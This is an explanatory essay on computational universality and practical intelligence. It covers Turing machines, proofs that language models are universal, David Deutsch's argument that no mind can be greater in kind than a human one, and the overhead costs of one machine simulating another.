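# Computational universality and practical intelligence: why minds that can compute the same things need not be equally capable

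## What does it mean to say that a mind is computationally universal?

A system is computationally universal if, given unlimited time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. The idea comes from the mathematical logic of the 1930s, and it explains why one general-purpose computer can run a spreadsheet, a chess program and a weather forecast without changes to its hardware. People have since applied the term to minds. If a human mind and an artificial mind are both universal, they are in some sense equal, and some thinkers, including the physicist David Deutsch, conclude that no mind could be greater in kind than a human one.

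A person with a pencil, an eraser and unlimited paper can compute any function that a data centre can, such as the millionth digit of π or the next word a chatbot will produce, by working through the same program one instruction at a time. The two are therefore equal in which functions they can compute, but it is far from obvious how much that equality matters. If the person manages one elementary step per second and works eight hours a day, they will need about 95 years to reproduce one second's work by a single processor running at a billion steps per second.

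### Turing's clerk

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) asked whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given formula of a standard logical system is provable. To show that no such procedure exists, he first had to define exactly what a mechanical procedure is. "Computer" was then a job title, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that many thousands of people in business, government and research did numerical work by rote. Turing's definition is an idealised description of what they did.

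Turing reduced a clerk's calculation to simple steps. The clerk writes symbols on squared paper, and a single strip of squares serves as well as a sheet. The clerk has a finite set of symbols and a finite number of "states of mind", and can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. The symbols in view and the current state of mind alone determine the next step. A Turing machine does the same work mechanically. It has an unlimited tape of squares, a head that scans one square at a time, a finite set of internal states, and a table of rules. Each rule has the form "in state *q*, on reading symbol *s*, write symbol *s′*, move one square left or right, and go into state *q′*". One of Turing's first examples uses four states to print 0 1 0 1 forever.

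Turing showed how to replace a "state of mind", which may sound too vague to build mathematics on, with a written note. He imagined a clerk who does one step of a computation per sitting, then leaves and forgets it. Before leaving, the clerk writes a note explaining how to continue. The note does everything the state of mind did, so the whole computation is now on paper, and another clerk or a machine can continue it.

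A table of rules can be written as a string of symbols, so one machine can read another machine's table from its tape. Turing devised a standard code for writing out any machine's table, then gave the complete table for one particular machine, now called the universal Turing machine. Given another machine's coded table on its tape, it prints the same sequence the other machine would have printed. It keeps a running record of the other machine's tape and state, searches the coded table for the instruction that applies, and writes out the next configuration. It treats the other machine's rules as data, as a laptop does with software.

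A universal machine can compute whatever some Turing machine can compute, but that does not include everything. Turing proved that no machine can take an arbitrary machine's table and determine whether that machine will ever print a 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) also gives a counting argument. All Turing machines can be listed one after another, but no list can hold all the functions on whole numbers, so most of these functions have no machine that computes them.

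The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out every mechanical procedure, or what logicians call an effective method. (The logician Alonzo Church reached an equivalent position independently in the same year as Turing.) An effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with only pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity, and that gives the right result in a finite number of steps if followed without error. The thesis can't be proved like a theorem because "effective" is an informal notion, and Turing conceded that the arguments for it must ultimately appeal to intuition. Still, the evidence for it is strong. Church's definition looked nothing like Turing's, and other logicians produced further ones, but they all picked out the same functions.

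The claim that minds can compute the same things depends on two others. The first, that a person with paper can do whatever a universal machine can do, is easy to defend because the machine is an idealised model of a person following a table of rules. The second, that a universal machine can do whatever a person can do, needs an extra premise. The Church-Turing thesis covers only work that takes no insight, so one must also assume that the brain's workings, including insight, are a physical process that some program could reproduce. Anyone who thinks a computer could in principle think as people do already accepts this premise.

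### How little it takes

Even very simple systems can be universal. Rule 110 is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, which all update together. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, except that it becomes 0 when it and both its neighbours are 1. Matthew Cook proved in 2004 that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can run any program given a suitable starting row. John Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid, is also universal. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are.

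A universal Turing machine can be very small. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published one in 2009, U15,2, that has 15 states and two symbols. Its table has only 30 entries, one of which means "stop", and a patient child could follow it by hand.

Rule 110 is computationally universal, but nobody would call it clever, or expect it to find a proof or plan a journey unless someone had worked out a starting row that encodes a program for doing so. Universality therefore can't be what makes one mind more capable than another.

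### A language model as a universal machine

The same lesson holds for language models. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) proved in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 is universal without any change to its weights.

A language model takes in a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a next token. In ordinary use, a program appends that token to the string and feeds the result back in, which is called autoregressive decoding. The obstacle to universality is the context window, the fixed maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once, because a Turing machine's tape has no such maximum. Schuurmans and colleagues avoided this limit with what they call generalised autoregressive decoding. The window starts at the beginning of a long string, and at each step the program adds the model's output to the end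 of the string and moves the window along by one token. The string works as a queue, so the model eventually reads everything in it, however long it is.

Logicians had studied almost the same arrangement decades earlier. A Lag system, which Hao Wang described in 1963, is a finite list of rules for rewriting a string. At each step it matches the first few symbols to a rule, adds that rule's output to the end, and deletes the first symbol. Wang showed that Lag systems are universal. But if every rule outputs exactly one symbol, the string stays the same length, and the system can simulate only a linear bounded automaton, a Turing machine confined to the stretch of tape its input occupies, which is not universal. Letting some rules output two symbols removes this limit, so Schuurmans and colleagues let the model output two symbols when a rule requires it and then end its reply with a stop token.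 They call this extended autoregressive decoding.

The hard part of the proof is making a queue simulate a tape head that moves both ways. Each rule reads the two symbols at the front of the queue, rewrites the first and moves it to the back. How a symbol changes can therefore depend on its right-hand neighbour but never on its left-hand one. Moving the head left is easy because the symbol just before the head marker has the marker on its right, so a rule can pass the marker to it. Moving right requires extra markers that circle the queue at two speeds until the slow one reaches the correct side. For a string of *n* symbols, a move left takes 2*n* steps and an ordinary move right takes *n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n*. With 100 symbols, that is 200 steps against 980,400, which suggests that simulating another machine can take many extra steps.

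They then applied the construction to U15,2, which produced a Lag system with 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Each symbol combines a tape symbol, a machine state (or a blank) and a position marker. Only 16 of the rules output two symbols. After some experimentation, they found a single system prompt, a block of standing instructions placed before every input, that contains the full rule set. Each call to the model consists of this prompt followed by the next two symbols in the queue, and the model has to reply with the output of the matching rule. To make the replies repeatable, they had the model always choose its most probable token and fixed every random seed. They tested all 2,027 cases, and the model got every one right. Any run of the Lag system, however long, consists only of these cases, so this finite check covers every possible computation.

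The model doesn't compute alone, since a program outside it still slides the window and appends the replies, but that program does no more than paper does for the clerk. Outside help is a more serious objection to an earlier proof by Schuurmans, from 2023, which relied on external text-parsing code to do part of the computing. The 2024 construction doesn't need that code.

Later models have far surpassed gemini-1.5-pro-001, but none of them computes a larger class of functions, because on the Church-Turing thesis there is no larger class. The proof that the older model is universal does not give it its successors' abilities. In this set-up, the model only follows U15,2's rules step by step. To get a theorem out of it, someone would have to write a theorem-proving program, encode it for U15,2, and wait, so the skill would come from the program rather than the model.

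Google later retired the Gemini model, so outsiders could no longer check the result. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) redid the proof on Llama 4, whose weights anyone can download, and cut the rules to 1,857. They also confirmed the 2024 paper's conjecture that an untrained network can be universal. They froze networks with random weights and trained only a codebook, which translates between the Lag system's symbols and the network's inputs and outputs. They tried three types of network with 30 random starts each, and once the networks were 64 units wide, every run found a codebook under which the network carried out all 1,857 rules correctly. Training the codebook partly replaced training the network, but the random network still had to combine symbols, because applying a rule means combining two and the codebook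 translates only one at a time.

Lewandowski and colleagues argue that training adds "programmability", the ease with which a user can get the computation they want. They also argue that when a trained model fails at planning or arithmetic, the fault must lie in the prompt and not in an inherent computational limit, since some prompt exists for any computable behaviour. This is correct about computability, but it doesn't explain much about why models fail, because the prompt may have to contain the entire method of solution and, as they acknowledge, long prompts without much structure are hard to find.

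### Finite brains and finite computers

All of these proofs idealise by assuming a tape that never runs out, as much time as the computation needs, and no mistakes. A clerk who errs on average once in a thousand steps has about one chance in 22,000 of completing ten thousand steps without a mistake. Real computers and people therefore need ways of catching errors to sustain a long computation.

The assumption about memory raises a more basic objection, because every physical device has finite memory and therefore a finite number of possible states. This makes it a finite-state machine, and finite-state machines are strictly less powerful than Turing machines. It cannot check whether the brackets in an expression match if the nesting may go arbitrarily deep, because at some depth it runs out of states to track the count. By the literal definition, then, no brain or data centre is universal.

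The objection is correct, but the description it offers in place of universality is close to useless. The number of possible states of a computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 2.4 billion digits. No one understands or designs a computer by going through a list of those states. Engineers instead use the short set of rules by which the machine would keep working if it had more memory.

A system can reasonably be called "approximately universal" if its rules would suffice for any computation and only limited memory and time stop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes digital computers this way, as able to compute anything an algorithm can compute until they run out of time or memory. A practical test is to add storage and see whether the system can do computations it couldn't do before. A laptop with a bigger disk can, and so can a clerk with more paper, though neither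 has been redesigned. A pocket calculator that can only add and multiply gains nothing from more paper unless a person is there to use it.

A person passes this test only with the paper. Turing justified the finite number of states in his model by remarking that "the human memory is necessarily limited", and the tape supplies the rest of the memory. Someone doing long multiplication entirely in their head runs out of room within a few lines. The clerk's lifespan does not limit the time available, since another clerk can take over from the note of instructions. A person, or a succession of people, is therefore universal in the approximate sense only together with an external record. The same is true of the language model, which has its growing string of tokens in place of the paper.

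### Computational class and capability

A mind's *computational class* is the set of functions it could compute with unlimited time and memory. Its *capability* is what it achieves with the time, memory, energy and data it actually has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with three machines. A supercomputer can do in minutes what would take a laptop decades, but the two belong to the same class and differ only in capability. A calculator belongs to a different class because it cannot do certain things a laptop can, even in principle.

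Proofs of universality establish which class of functions a machine can compute, regardless of how long it takes. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that differences in computing resources can matter philosophically too. He allows that it may be of no philosophical interest whether a computation takes 10 seconds or 20, but he argues that the gaps that matter in the study of computing resources are usually so vast that one has to regard them as differences in quality as well. One of his examples is the difference between writing down a thousand-digit number and counting up to it. Both tasks are computable, but a child could write the number in about ten minutes, while no computer that anyone will ever build could finish the counting.

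## Why do some thinkers conclude that no mind can be greater in kind than a human one?

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, accepts that one mind can be far faster than another or have far more memory, but he argues that this doesn't make it greater in kind, because people can use technology to catch up. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he rejected the worry that artificial minds might become so good at thinking that people would be like insects to them.

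David Deutsch's claim covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can do every kind of thinking people can, including science, art and falling in love. His argument has one part about hardware and another about software, and he explained both to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *David Deutsch* (2022).

### Speed and memory

The hardware half of the argument starts from the brain's universality, which means that its hardware can limit only its speed and memory. Deutsch accepts that these limits matter. One of his examples is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. People couldn't solve many instances of it within the age of the universe. But he holds that people can increase their speed and memory to match any other entity's. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people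 can use that computer, or the technology behind it, to think just as fast.

Deutsch argues that special hardware could not give an alien or an AGI an ability that people could never have. He imagines someone born without the part of the brain that produces love. That part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and changes in the concentration of chemicals. A device that computed the same signals and adjusted the same chemicals would do the same job, and a person fitted with it could feel love. The same would be true of a part that produced mathematical insight.

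If the missing part does something computable, the reply works. But the person gains the ability only after someone works out what the device must compute and builds it. The thought experiment also puts no limit on the device's size. If the device were a thousand times larger than a brain, it would be odd to call the combination a human mind with an added part.

### Universal explainers

A laptop is a universal computer, but it can't explain anything without the right program. Deutsch makes a similar point in *Creative Blocks*, an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, where he argues that if an AGI ever exists, the person will be the running program, not the computer. Unlike today's laptops, people are in his terms *universal explainers*, beings that can create and understand any explanation that can be understood at all.

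Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch thinks people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. In *The Deutsch Files III*, a conversation with the investor Naval (2024), he compared this with biological evolution, which moves in small random steps that the organism has to survive. Evolution could never produce a system for deflecting asteroids, because dangerous impacts come millions of years apart and so exert no selection pressure on the steps in between. But an aeronautical engineer can propose a new kind of tailplane in one sentence and find its faults without building a series of aeroplanes that won't fly. Deutsch means that explanation can skip such intermediate steps when he says that people "can get to any idea".

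The comparison shows that explanation reaches further than evolution, but not that it reaches everything. To support the broader claim, Deutsch relies on an argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which the forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes at length. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality are beyond the human brain. Deutsch argues that if the brain only lacks speed and memory, computers can help, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If it lacks something that no automation could supply, he says, Rees's suggestion amounts to claiming that the world can't be explained, which he considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

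This inference needs another step, because someone can believe that everything has an explanation and still doubt that every explainer can grasp every explanation. Deutsch told Patel that anyone who calls something impossible owes an explanation of why it is impossible, as logicians can give for undecidable propositions. That is a fair demand of anyone who asserts a limit on human understanding, but it gives no reason to think there is no limit.

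Deutsch's argument also requires the ability to explain to be all or nothing, because if it came in degrees, people might have a large but limited amount of it. Patel challenged this with the example of a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps on a door handle, having never seen another cat do so. The cat seems to have made a guess and tried it out. If that is a limited form of creativity, human creativity might be limited too. Deutsch replied that genes can supply very sophisticated programs for coping with new surroundings. A wolf chasing a rabbit runs through a pattern of trees it has never seen, but another wolf with the same program would do the same thing in the same place.

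Deutsch may well be right about cats and wolves, but a mind that could create some explanations and not others is still conceivable. In the book, he calls it his "guess" that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer. He allows that there could be intermediate levels of universality, and only tentatively assumes there are none. He also told Naval that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of AGI, which he thinks nobody has yet.

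### The argument in premises

Put together, the two halves make the following argument.

1. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate anything that physical objects do, including what brains do. This is a further claim, about physics. Deutsch says he has proved a version of it on the condition that quantum theory is true.
2. A human brain, given outside memory, is a universal computer. This follows from computability theory.
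3. A human brain can therefore carry out any computation that an AGI can, given enough time and memory. This follows from computability theory and the two premises above.
4. Technology can raise people's speed and memory to match those of any other mind. This is a further claim, about engineering.
5. People are universal explainers. This is a further claim, and a philosophical one.
6. An AGI would be a universal explainer too, and there is no higher level for it to reach. This is a further claim, though the part about a higher level follows if people really can understand everything that can be understood.

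These thinkers conclude that people and AGIs can think the same range of thoughts, and differ only in speed, memory and knowledge.

In this argument, computability theory establishes only which computations a person could carry out, and a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. A clerk who worked through an AGI's program by hand would eventually write down its discoveries as rows of symbols, but might not understand any of them. To conclude that people could understand the discoveries, Deutsch needs the further claim that people are universal explainers, which no theorem proves.

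### People, apes and copies

If everyone runs on universal hardware and everyone can explain, then people must differ mostly in what they know and what they want to learn. Patel objected that between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people struggle to find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could have invented a quantum algorithm. Deutsch said that they could come to understand quantum computing, although they might first have to learn much of a culture they hadn't grown up in. He accepts that brain damage can limit a person's hardware, but thinks it can't account for a group as large as a quarter of the population.

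Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores, he said, correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that parents might unconsciously respond to some trait that identical twins share, such as an aspect of their appearance, in a way that affects their scores. That is possible, but he couldn't name the trait, so Patel had the stronger argument. The twin data don't refute Deutsch, because he accepts that genes can shape a mind's starting software as well as its hardware, but they do make it harder to believe that the differences are easy to change.

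Deutsch has better evidence from history. His 2019 essay describes hundreds of thousands of years in which people could think but invented almost nothing, and he blames cultures that trained children out of having new ideas. Whatever the cause, science has grown far too quickly over the last few centuries for changes in the brain to explain it. The same kind of brain can evidently support very different levels of achievement, though this doesn't settle whether a better brain could support still higher ones.

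Deutsch thinks people can be equal in kind but differ in capability. In the Oxford Martin School essay, he writes that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people.

Deutsch also guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind. Transferring the program would require intricate changes to the ape's neurons, and the brain would have much less memory than a human's. But he doubts that the smaller memory would matter much, because people never use all of their memory at once. He wasn't using his knowledge of the piano, for example, while he talked to Patel. He says the project would be highly immoral because it would deliberately create a person in deficient hardware.

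If an ape's hardware could support a human mind, then the gap between apes and people, which Deutsch regards as a gap in kind, is mostly a gap in software. This creates a problem for the rest of his argument, because it means that software alone can make one mind greater in kind than another, even when both run on universal hardware. Universal hardware therefore doesn't by itself prevent people from being surpassed as apes were. Deutsch has to show that no further step of this sort is possible, and the only premise he could use to show it is the one about universal explainers.

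Copying might also give an AGI an advantage over humans, since a program can quickly spread to many computers. Deutsch told Naval that this would produce many more minds but no explosion, because computing power costs money. Two copies sharing one computer each get half its memory and processor time, and running a copy on a second computer requires someone to buy that computer. These costs do limit copying, but the limit isn't very low, because an AGI that earned more than its hardware cost could keep buying more. Deutsch also assumes that an AGI would own the computer it runs on, since otherwise it would be a slave. A company that didn't share his view of AGI rights could run as many copies as it could afford.

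### Language models and the GPT-8 question

Deutsch doesn't believe that language models are AGIs, or that improving them leads to one. The summary of *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, his recorded talk with the literary scholar Clifford Siskin, includes the line "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI." One reason he gave in his 2019 essay is that chess programs got better as programmers confined them ever more narrowly to moves likely to win, whereas an AGI could decide to stop trying to win, or invent a different game. He still held this view in September 2025, when Digital Trends' *The father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person, not a program* reported that he saw no sign of AGI. The sign he was waiting for was a theory of what general intelligence is, not something in a machine's behaviour.

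That same month, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch about a hypothetical future model, GPT-8. Altman asked whether it would be an AGI if it worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics, and could explain how it had done so. Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

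This is hard to reconcile with his insistence that outputs alone can't prove intelligence. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* gives his later explanation that thinking is primarily about choosing motivations. He would be persuaded by a model's account of why it chose to work on quantum gravity and how it reached its solution, but a correct theory produced in response to a prompt might not be enough.

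Parts of Altman's example have since come closer to happening. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that within ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and a candidate framework for quantising gravity. The physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran developed the framework with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Inc. Russia reported that physicists were still debating his paper and that it was too early to call the work a full quantum theory of gravity. People still set the research agenda and supplied the initial strategies, so the systems hadn't chosen their own problems in the way Deutsch requires. Deutsch seems to have said nothing publicly about the theorems AI proved in 2026.

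If these systems aren't AGIs, Deutsch's argument for equality doesn't apply to them. A program that isn't a person in his sense could outdo every living mathematician without contradicting any of the six premises. Deutsch makes a separate claim about such programs. When Patel asked him about a program that learns to make a trillion dollars on the stock market, he replied that the valuable thing would be its maker's idea of how to search for trades. He said that most economic value comes from new knowledge, such as the idea that people would want a smartphone, and that no program short of an AGI could have such an idea. If a language model came up with a comparable idea unprompted, he would have to give up either this claim or his view that language models aren't AGIs.

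### Can people keep up?

The argument depends heavily on the premise that technology can equalise speed and memory. Patel told Deutsch that he doubted human brains could be "arbitrarily and easily expanded", and arithmetic shows why this objection is serious. If a person hands half the work on a problem to a computer so fast that its share takes no time, the person still has to do the other half, so the whole job goes only twice as fast. Handing over 90 per cent makes it ten times as fast. To keep pace with a mind that thinks a thousand times faster, the person would have to hand over at least 99.9 per cent of the work.

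One commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* accepts that his future self could come to understand anything if new hardware joined his brain slowly and seamlessly enough to become part of his mind. But he says that future self couldn't explain it all to him as he is now, any more than he could explain semiconductor physics to himself at kindergarten age. Deutsch would presumably answer that the child and the adult are the same kind of mind, since he told Naval that children are universal. That answer doesn't refute the commenter's point, because the child still can't follow the physics.

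Deutsch's best reply to the arithmetic is that people might one day become programs themselves. In the 2019 essay he suggests that "digital immortality" is on the horizon for humans, perhaps sooner than AGI. A mind running on a computer could move to a faster one, just as an AGI could, and would no longer be limited by the speed of a biological brain. This would make the premise about technology much more plausible. But the reply depends on whether AGI or brain copying comes first. An AGI could use faster chips as soon as someone made them, while people would have to wait until someone had learned to copy a brain into software, which no one has done yet.

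Anyone who says that people could catch up through augmentation also concedes that they are behind without it. Deutsch can grant this because, in his view, the gap is one of technology and not of kind, like the gap between someone with a pencil and someone without. His position is consistent, but it makes "no greater in kind" much less reassuring than it sounds, because being able in principle to acquire a technology is little help to people who need it before they have it.

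The comfort this premise gives also depends on what counts as augmentation. A review of *The Beginning of Infinity* on the website Fourmilab says that people can in principle explain everything, either by persisting or by building the tools they need, and it lists "perhaps our own intellectually transcendent descendents" among those tools. If building a superior mind counts as extending one's own, no mind could ever be evidence that people have limits, because people could always take credit for making it.

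### Wolfram's principle

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). His principle of computational equivalence holds that almost every process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations of equal sophistication. Rule 110 is important evidence for him because, if something so simple is universal, then most systems that behave in complicated ways probably are too, and there is no higher level for any of them to reach. Wolfram includes brains among these systems, along with turbulent fluids and the weather, so on his view an artificial mind couldn't be more sophisticated than a human one.

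Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence is an unproven hypothesis, and it treats far more things as equal than Deutsch would accept. Deutsch sees a difference in kind between a person and an ape, while Wolfram's measure puts a person and a thunderstorm on the same level, even though only the person can prove theorems. The measure ignores what a system computes and how many steps it needs, so it can't show whether an artificial mind could surpass people by as much as people surpass thunderstorms.

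## What does it cost for one universal machine to imitate another?

A universal machine can imitate any other machine, but it usually needs several steps of its own for each step it imitates. The extra time and memory are its *simulation overhead*. The overhead can be a modest multiple or so large that the imitation would never finish in practice, but the machine counts as universal either way.

### One tape or two

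Turing's machine has a single tape. Adding more tapes, each with its own head, doesn't let it compute any new functions, but it can save a lot of time. Suppose a machine has to check whether a string of *n* symbols reads the same backwards. With two tapes, it copies the string onto the second one, winds one head back to the start and compares the two copies in opposite directions, which takes about 3*n* steps. With one tape, it has to move its head back and forth between the two ends of the string. Its fixed number of internal states limits how much information it can carry on each trip, so the check takes on the order of *n*² steps.

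A one-tape machine can always imitate *T* steps of a many-tape machine in about *T*² steps, and in some cases it can't do much better. In *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines* (1966), Hennie and Stearns proved that a two-tape machine can do it in about *T* log *T* steps, however many tapes the original has. Both figures leave out a constant factor that depends on the machine being imitated but not on *T*. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so without that factor, at a billion steps per second, a million-step computation takes the original machine a thousandth of a second, the two-tape machine a fiftieth of a second, and the one-tape machine 17 minutes.

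Hennie and Stearns's method puts all the original tapes side by side as tracks on one long storage tape. The symbols that the original machine is currently reading must line up in one "home" column, so when the original moves a head, the imitating machine has to shift that head's track. Shifting whole tracks at every step would take about *T*² steps again. Hennie and Stearns avoided this by dividing the tape on each side of the home column into areas of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on columns, each with room for twice as many symbols as it normally holds. Most moves affect only the nearest areas, which have room for the extra symbols. When those areas fill up or run empty, the machine rebalances them with the next area out, using its second tape as scratch space. Rebalancing an area twice as large takes twice as long but happens half as often, so each of the roughly log *T* area sizes adds about the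 same total time.

Ordinary computers have a further advantage over Turing machines because they can access any memory address directly, without moving through the ones in between. In *Separating RAM and Multitape Turing Machines with Short Random Oracles*, Chen and Wang (2026) give strong evidence that a multi-tape machine needs nearly *n*² steps to imitate *n* steps of such a computer. Their proof applies to machines that can consult a shared table of random answers, so it doesn't prove the bound for machines without one.

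Overhead also depends on the method of imitation. The construction that proved a Gemini model universal was very slow. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2026) proved that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, can be much faster. If the machine being copied uses *s* squares of tape, a transformer needs about *s*ᶜ steps for each of the machine's steps, and *c* can be as small as we like if the transformer is large enough. With *c* at 0.1 and a million squares, the transformer takes about four steps for each of the machine's, ignoring constant factors.

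### More time solves more problems

The efficiency of imitation matters for the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965. Roughly, if one time limit grows faster than another by more than a logarithmic factor, then there is a problem that some program can solve within the longer limit but no program can solve within the shorter one.

The proof builds such a problem. For example, the short limit could be *n*² steps and the long one *n*³, where *n* is the length of the input. A machine D reads the coded table of some machine M, then runs M on that code while a clock counts up to *n*³ steps. If M answers "yes" before time runs out, D answers "no". Otherwise, D answers "yes".

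Suppose a faster machine, N, always gives the same answers as D but within *n*² steps. When D is given N's code as input, it takes about *n*² log *n* steps to run N. That is less than *n*³ once the code is long enough, and anyone can lengthen the code by adding instructions that N never uses. D therefore finishes running N in time and gives the opposite answer. This contradicts the assumption that N always agrees with D, so N can't exist.

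D and all the machines it is compared with belong to the same computational class. Any universal machine could solve D's problem given enough time, and the theorem sets a lower bound on the time needed. The logarithm in the theorem comes directly from the overhead that Hennie and Stearns achieved, because D incurs that overhead.

Giving Turing machines a constant factor more time doesn't let them solve more problems, because a designer can always speed a machine up by a constant factor by packing several symbols into each square of its tape. In some models of computation closer to real computers, that much extra time is enough to solve new problems.

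D's problem is artificial, and for decades researchers could prove a lower bound of this kind for very few everyday problems. Majumdar (2026), in *Pushdown Reachability Requires $N^2$ Time on Multitape Turing Machines*, added one that comes up when engineers analyse software. A pushdown automaton is a simple machine with a finite set of states and a stack, which is a pile of notes from which it can take only the top one. The problem is to determine whether it can get from one given state to another, starting and ending with an empty stack. Majumdar showed how to encode *T* steps of any Turing machine in an automaton of size roughly √*T*. An algorithm that solved the problem for an automaton of size *N* in *N*^1.9 steps could therefore find the result of any *T*-step computation in about *T*^0.95 steps, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out.

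### Small machines, slow and fast

Knowing that a machine is universal is little help in predicting its speed, as the history of very small universal machines shows. In 1956 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked how small such a machine could be, counting its states and symbols. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) surveys what followed. Some of the earliest small machines were reasonably fast. Their slowdown was polynomial, meaning that it grew like a fixed power of *t*, the number of steps they copied. In 1962 Marvin Minsky found a smaller machine with seven states and four symbols, and others later used his technique to produce a family of machines, but all of them, including Minsky's, seemed to be exponentially slow.

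Minsky's machine imitated other Turing machines indirectly, by imitating a 2-tag system that imitated them. A 2-tag system reads the first symbol of a string, adds some symbols to the end according to a rule, and deletes the first two. Its imitation of the Turing machine was the slow part, because John Cocke and Minsky had treated the tape on each side of the head as a number and written that number in unary, as a row of that many symbols. A stretch of tape with 100 binary digits could need a row of 2¹⁰⁰ symbols, or about 10³⁰. To read one digit, the system had to go through the whole row to find out whether its length was odd or even.

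For forty years it looked possible that small universal machines had to be slow. Woods and Neary (2006), in *On the time complexity of 2-tag systems and small universal Turing machines*, then found a way to work with the digits directly. A 2-tag system can't easily pick out one symbol by its position, so theirs marks every second unmarked symbol and repeats this until only the symbol it wants is unmarked. Each pass halves the number of candidates, so even a long string needs few passes. This gave the small machines a running time of at most about *t*⁸ log⁴ *t*, and later work cut it to *t*⁴ log² *t*.

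The machines themselves stayed the same. Minsky's 1962 table of rules was already universal before 2006, when people learned a better way to write programs for it.

Imitation with a polynomial slowdown can still be very slow. Leaving out constants, *t*⁴ log² *t* for a computation of 1,000 steps comes to about 10¹⁴ steps. At a billion steps per second, the original computation takes a millionth of a second and the imitation takes about 28 hours. U15,2, the machine that the Gemini model imitated, belongs to a group with a bound of *t*⁶, which gives about 32 years for the same computation. Two-counter machines, which can only add one to either of two numbers, subtract one, and check for zero, are also universal, but with the methods known in 2011 their slowdown was doubly exponential. Imitating ten steps could take something like 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, a number with 309 digits.

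Researchers in this field have long known that proving a system universal does not show that it is efficient. When Hava Siegelmann and Maurice Margenstern built a universal network of nine artificial neurons by imitating 2-tag systems, they warned that they had proved "only Turing universality", not efficiency. After the 2006 discovery, their network turned out to be efficient too.

### A language model on paper

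A person with paper is also a universal machine, so we can estimate the overhead of a person imitating a language model. To produce one token, a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) multiplies almost every parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total. This gives the usual rule of thumb of two operations per parameter, which *How fast can an LLM go?* derives. The total is then 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token.

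If each operation takes ten seconds and the person never stops, one token takes 1.4 × 10¹² seconds, or roughly 44,000 years. At eight hours a day, it takes 133,000 years. Printed at 3,000 numbers to the page, the parameters fill about 23 million pages, and the person has to go through all of them for every token. Turning the pages adds little time, since the arithmetic for each page takes nearly 17 hours.

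All of these assumptions are open to argument, so the table shows what happens when each one becomes ten times more favourable.

| Assumption | Starting value | Ten times better | Years per token | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | – | – | 44,000 | 23 million |
| Size of the model | 70 billion parameters | 7 billion | 4,400 | 2.3 million |
| Share of parameters used per token | all | one tenth | 4,400 | 23 million |
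| Time per operation | 10 seconds | 1 second | 4,400 | 23 million |
| People sharing the work | 1 | 10 | 4,400 | 23 million |
| Numbers per page | 3,000 | 30,000 | 44,000 | 2.3 million |
| All changed | – | – | 4.4 | 230,000 |

Even with every assumption made more favorable, a reply of 100 tokens would take more than four centuries. The estimate also understates the time in some ways. Ten seconds is quick for multiplying two long decimals without a calculator, and the estimate leaves out the work of relating each token to the ones before it. It also covers only one token, but the person would have to process every token of the user's message before starting the reply.

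Specialised Cerebras hardware runs a model of this size at about 1,500 tokens per second, according to a benchmark cited in *llms can be faster*. That is about two million billion times faster than the person. Old computers are also in the same class as new ones, but they are much slower. PC Gamer's *Forget megabucks Nvidia GPUs, apparently all you need to run an LLM* reports that a Pentium II processor from 1997 ran a modern language model at 0.0093 tokens per second, or one token every 108 seconds. The magazine estimates that current hardware is very roughly 20,000 times faster.

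People do try this on a smaller scale. In *Mining Bitcoin with pencil and paper* (2014), Ken Shirriff worked through part of the calculation behind Bitcoin by hand and estimated his speed at 0.67 hashes a day. A hash is one attempt at the puzzle that Bitcoin miners race to solve. *Pen & Paper LM 160* describes a language model small enough to run on paper, which only predicts which of twelve labels, such as "plan", "check" and "done", should come next.

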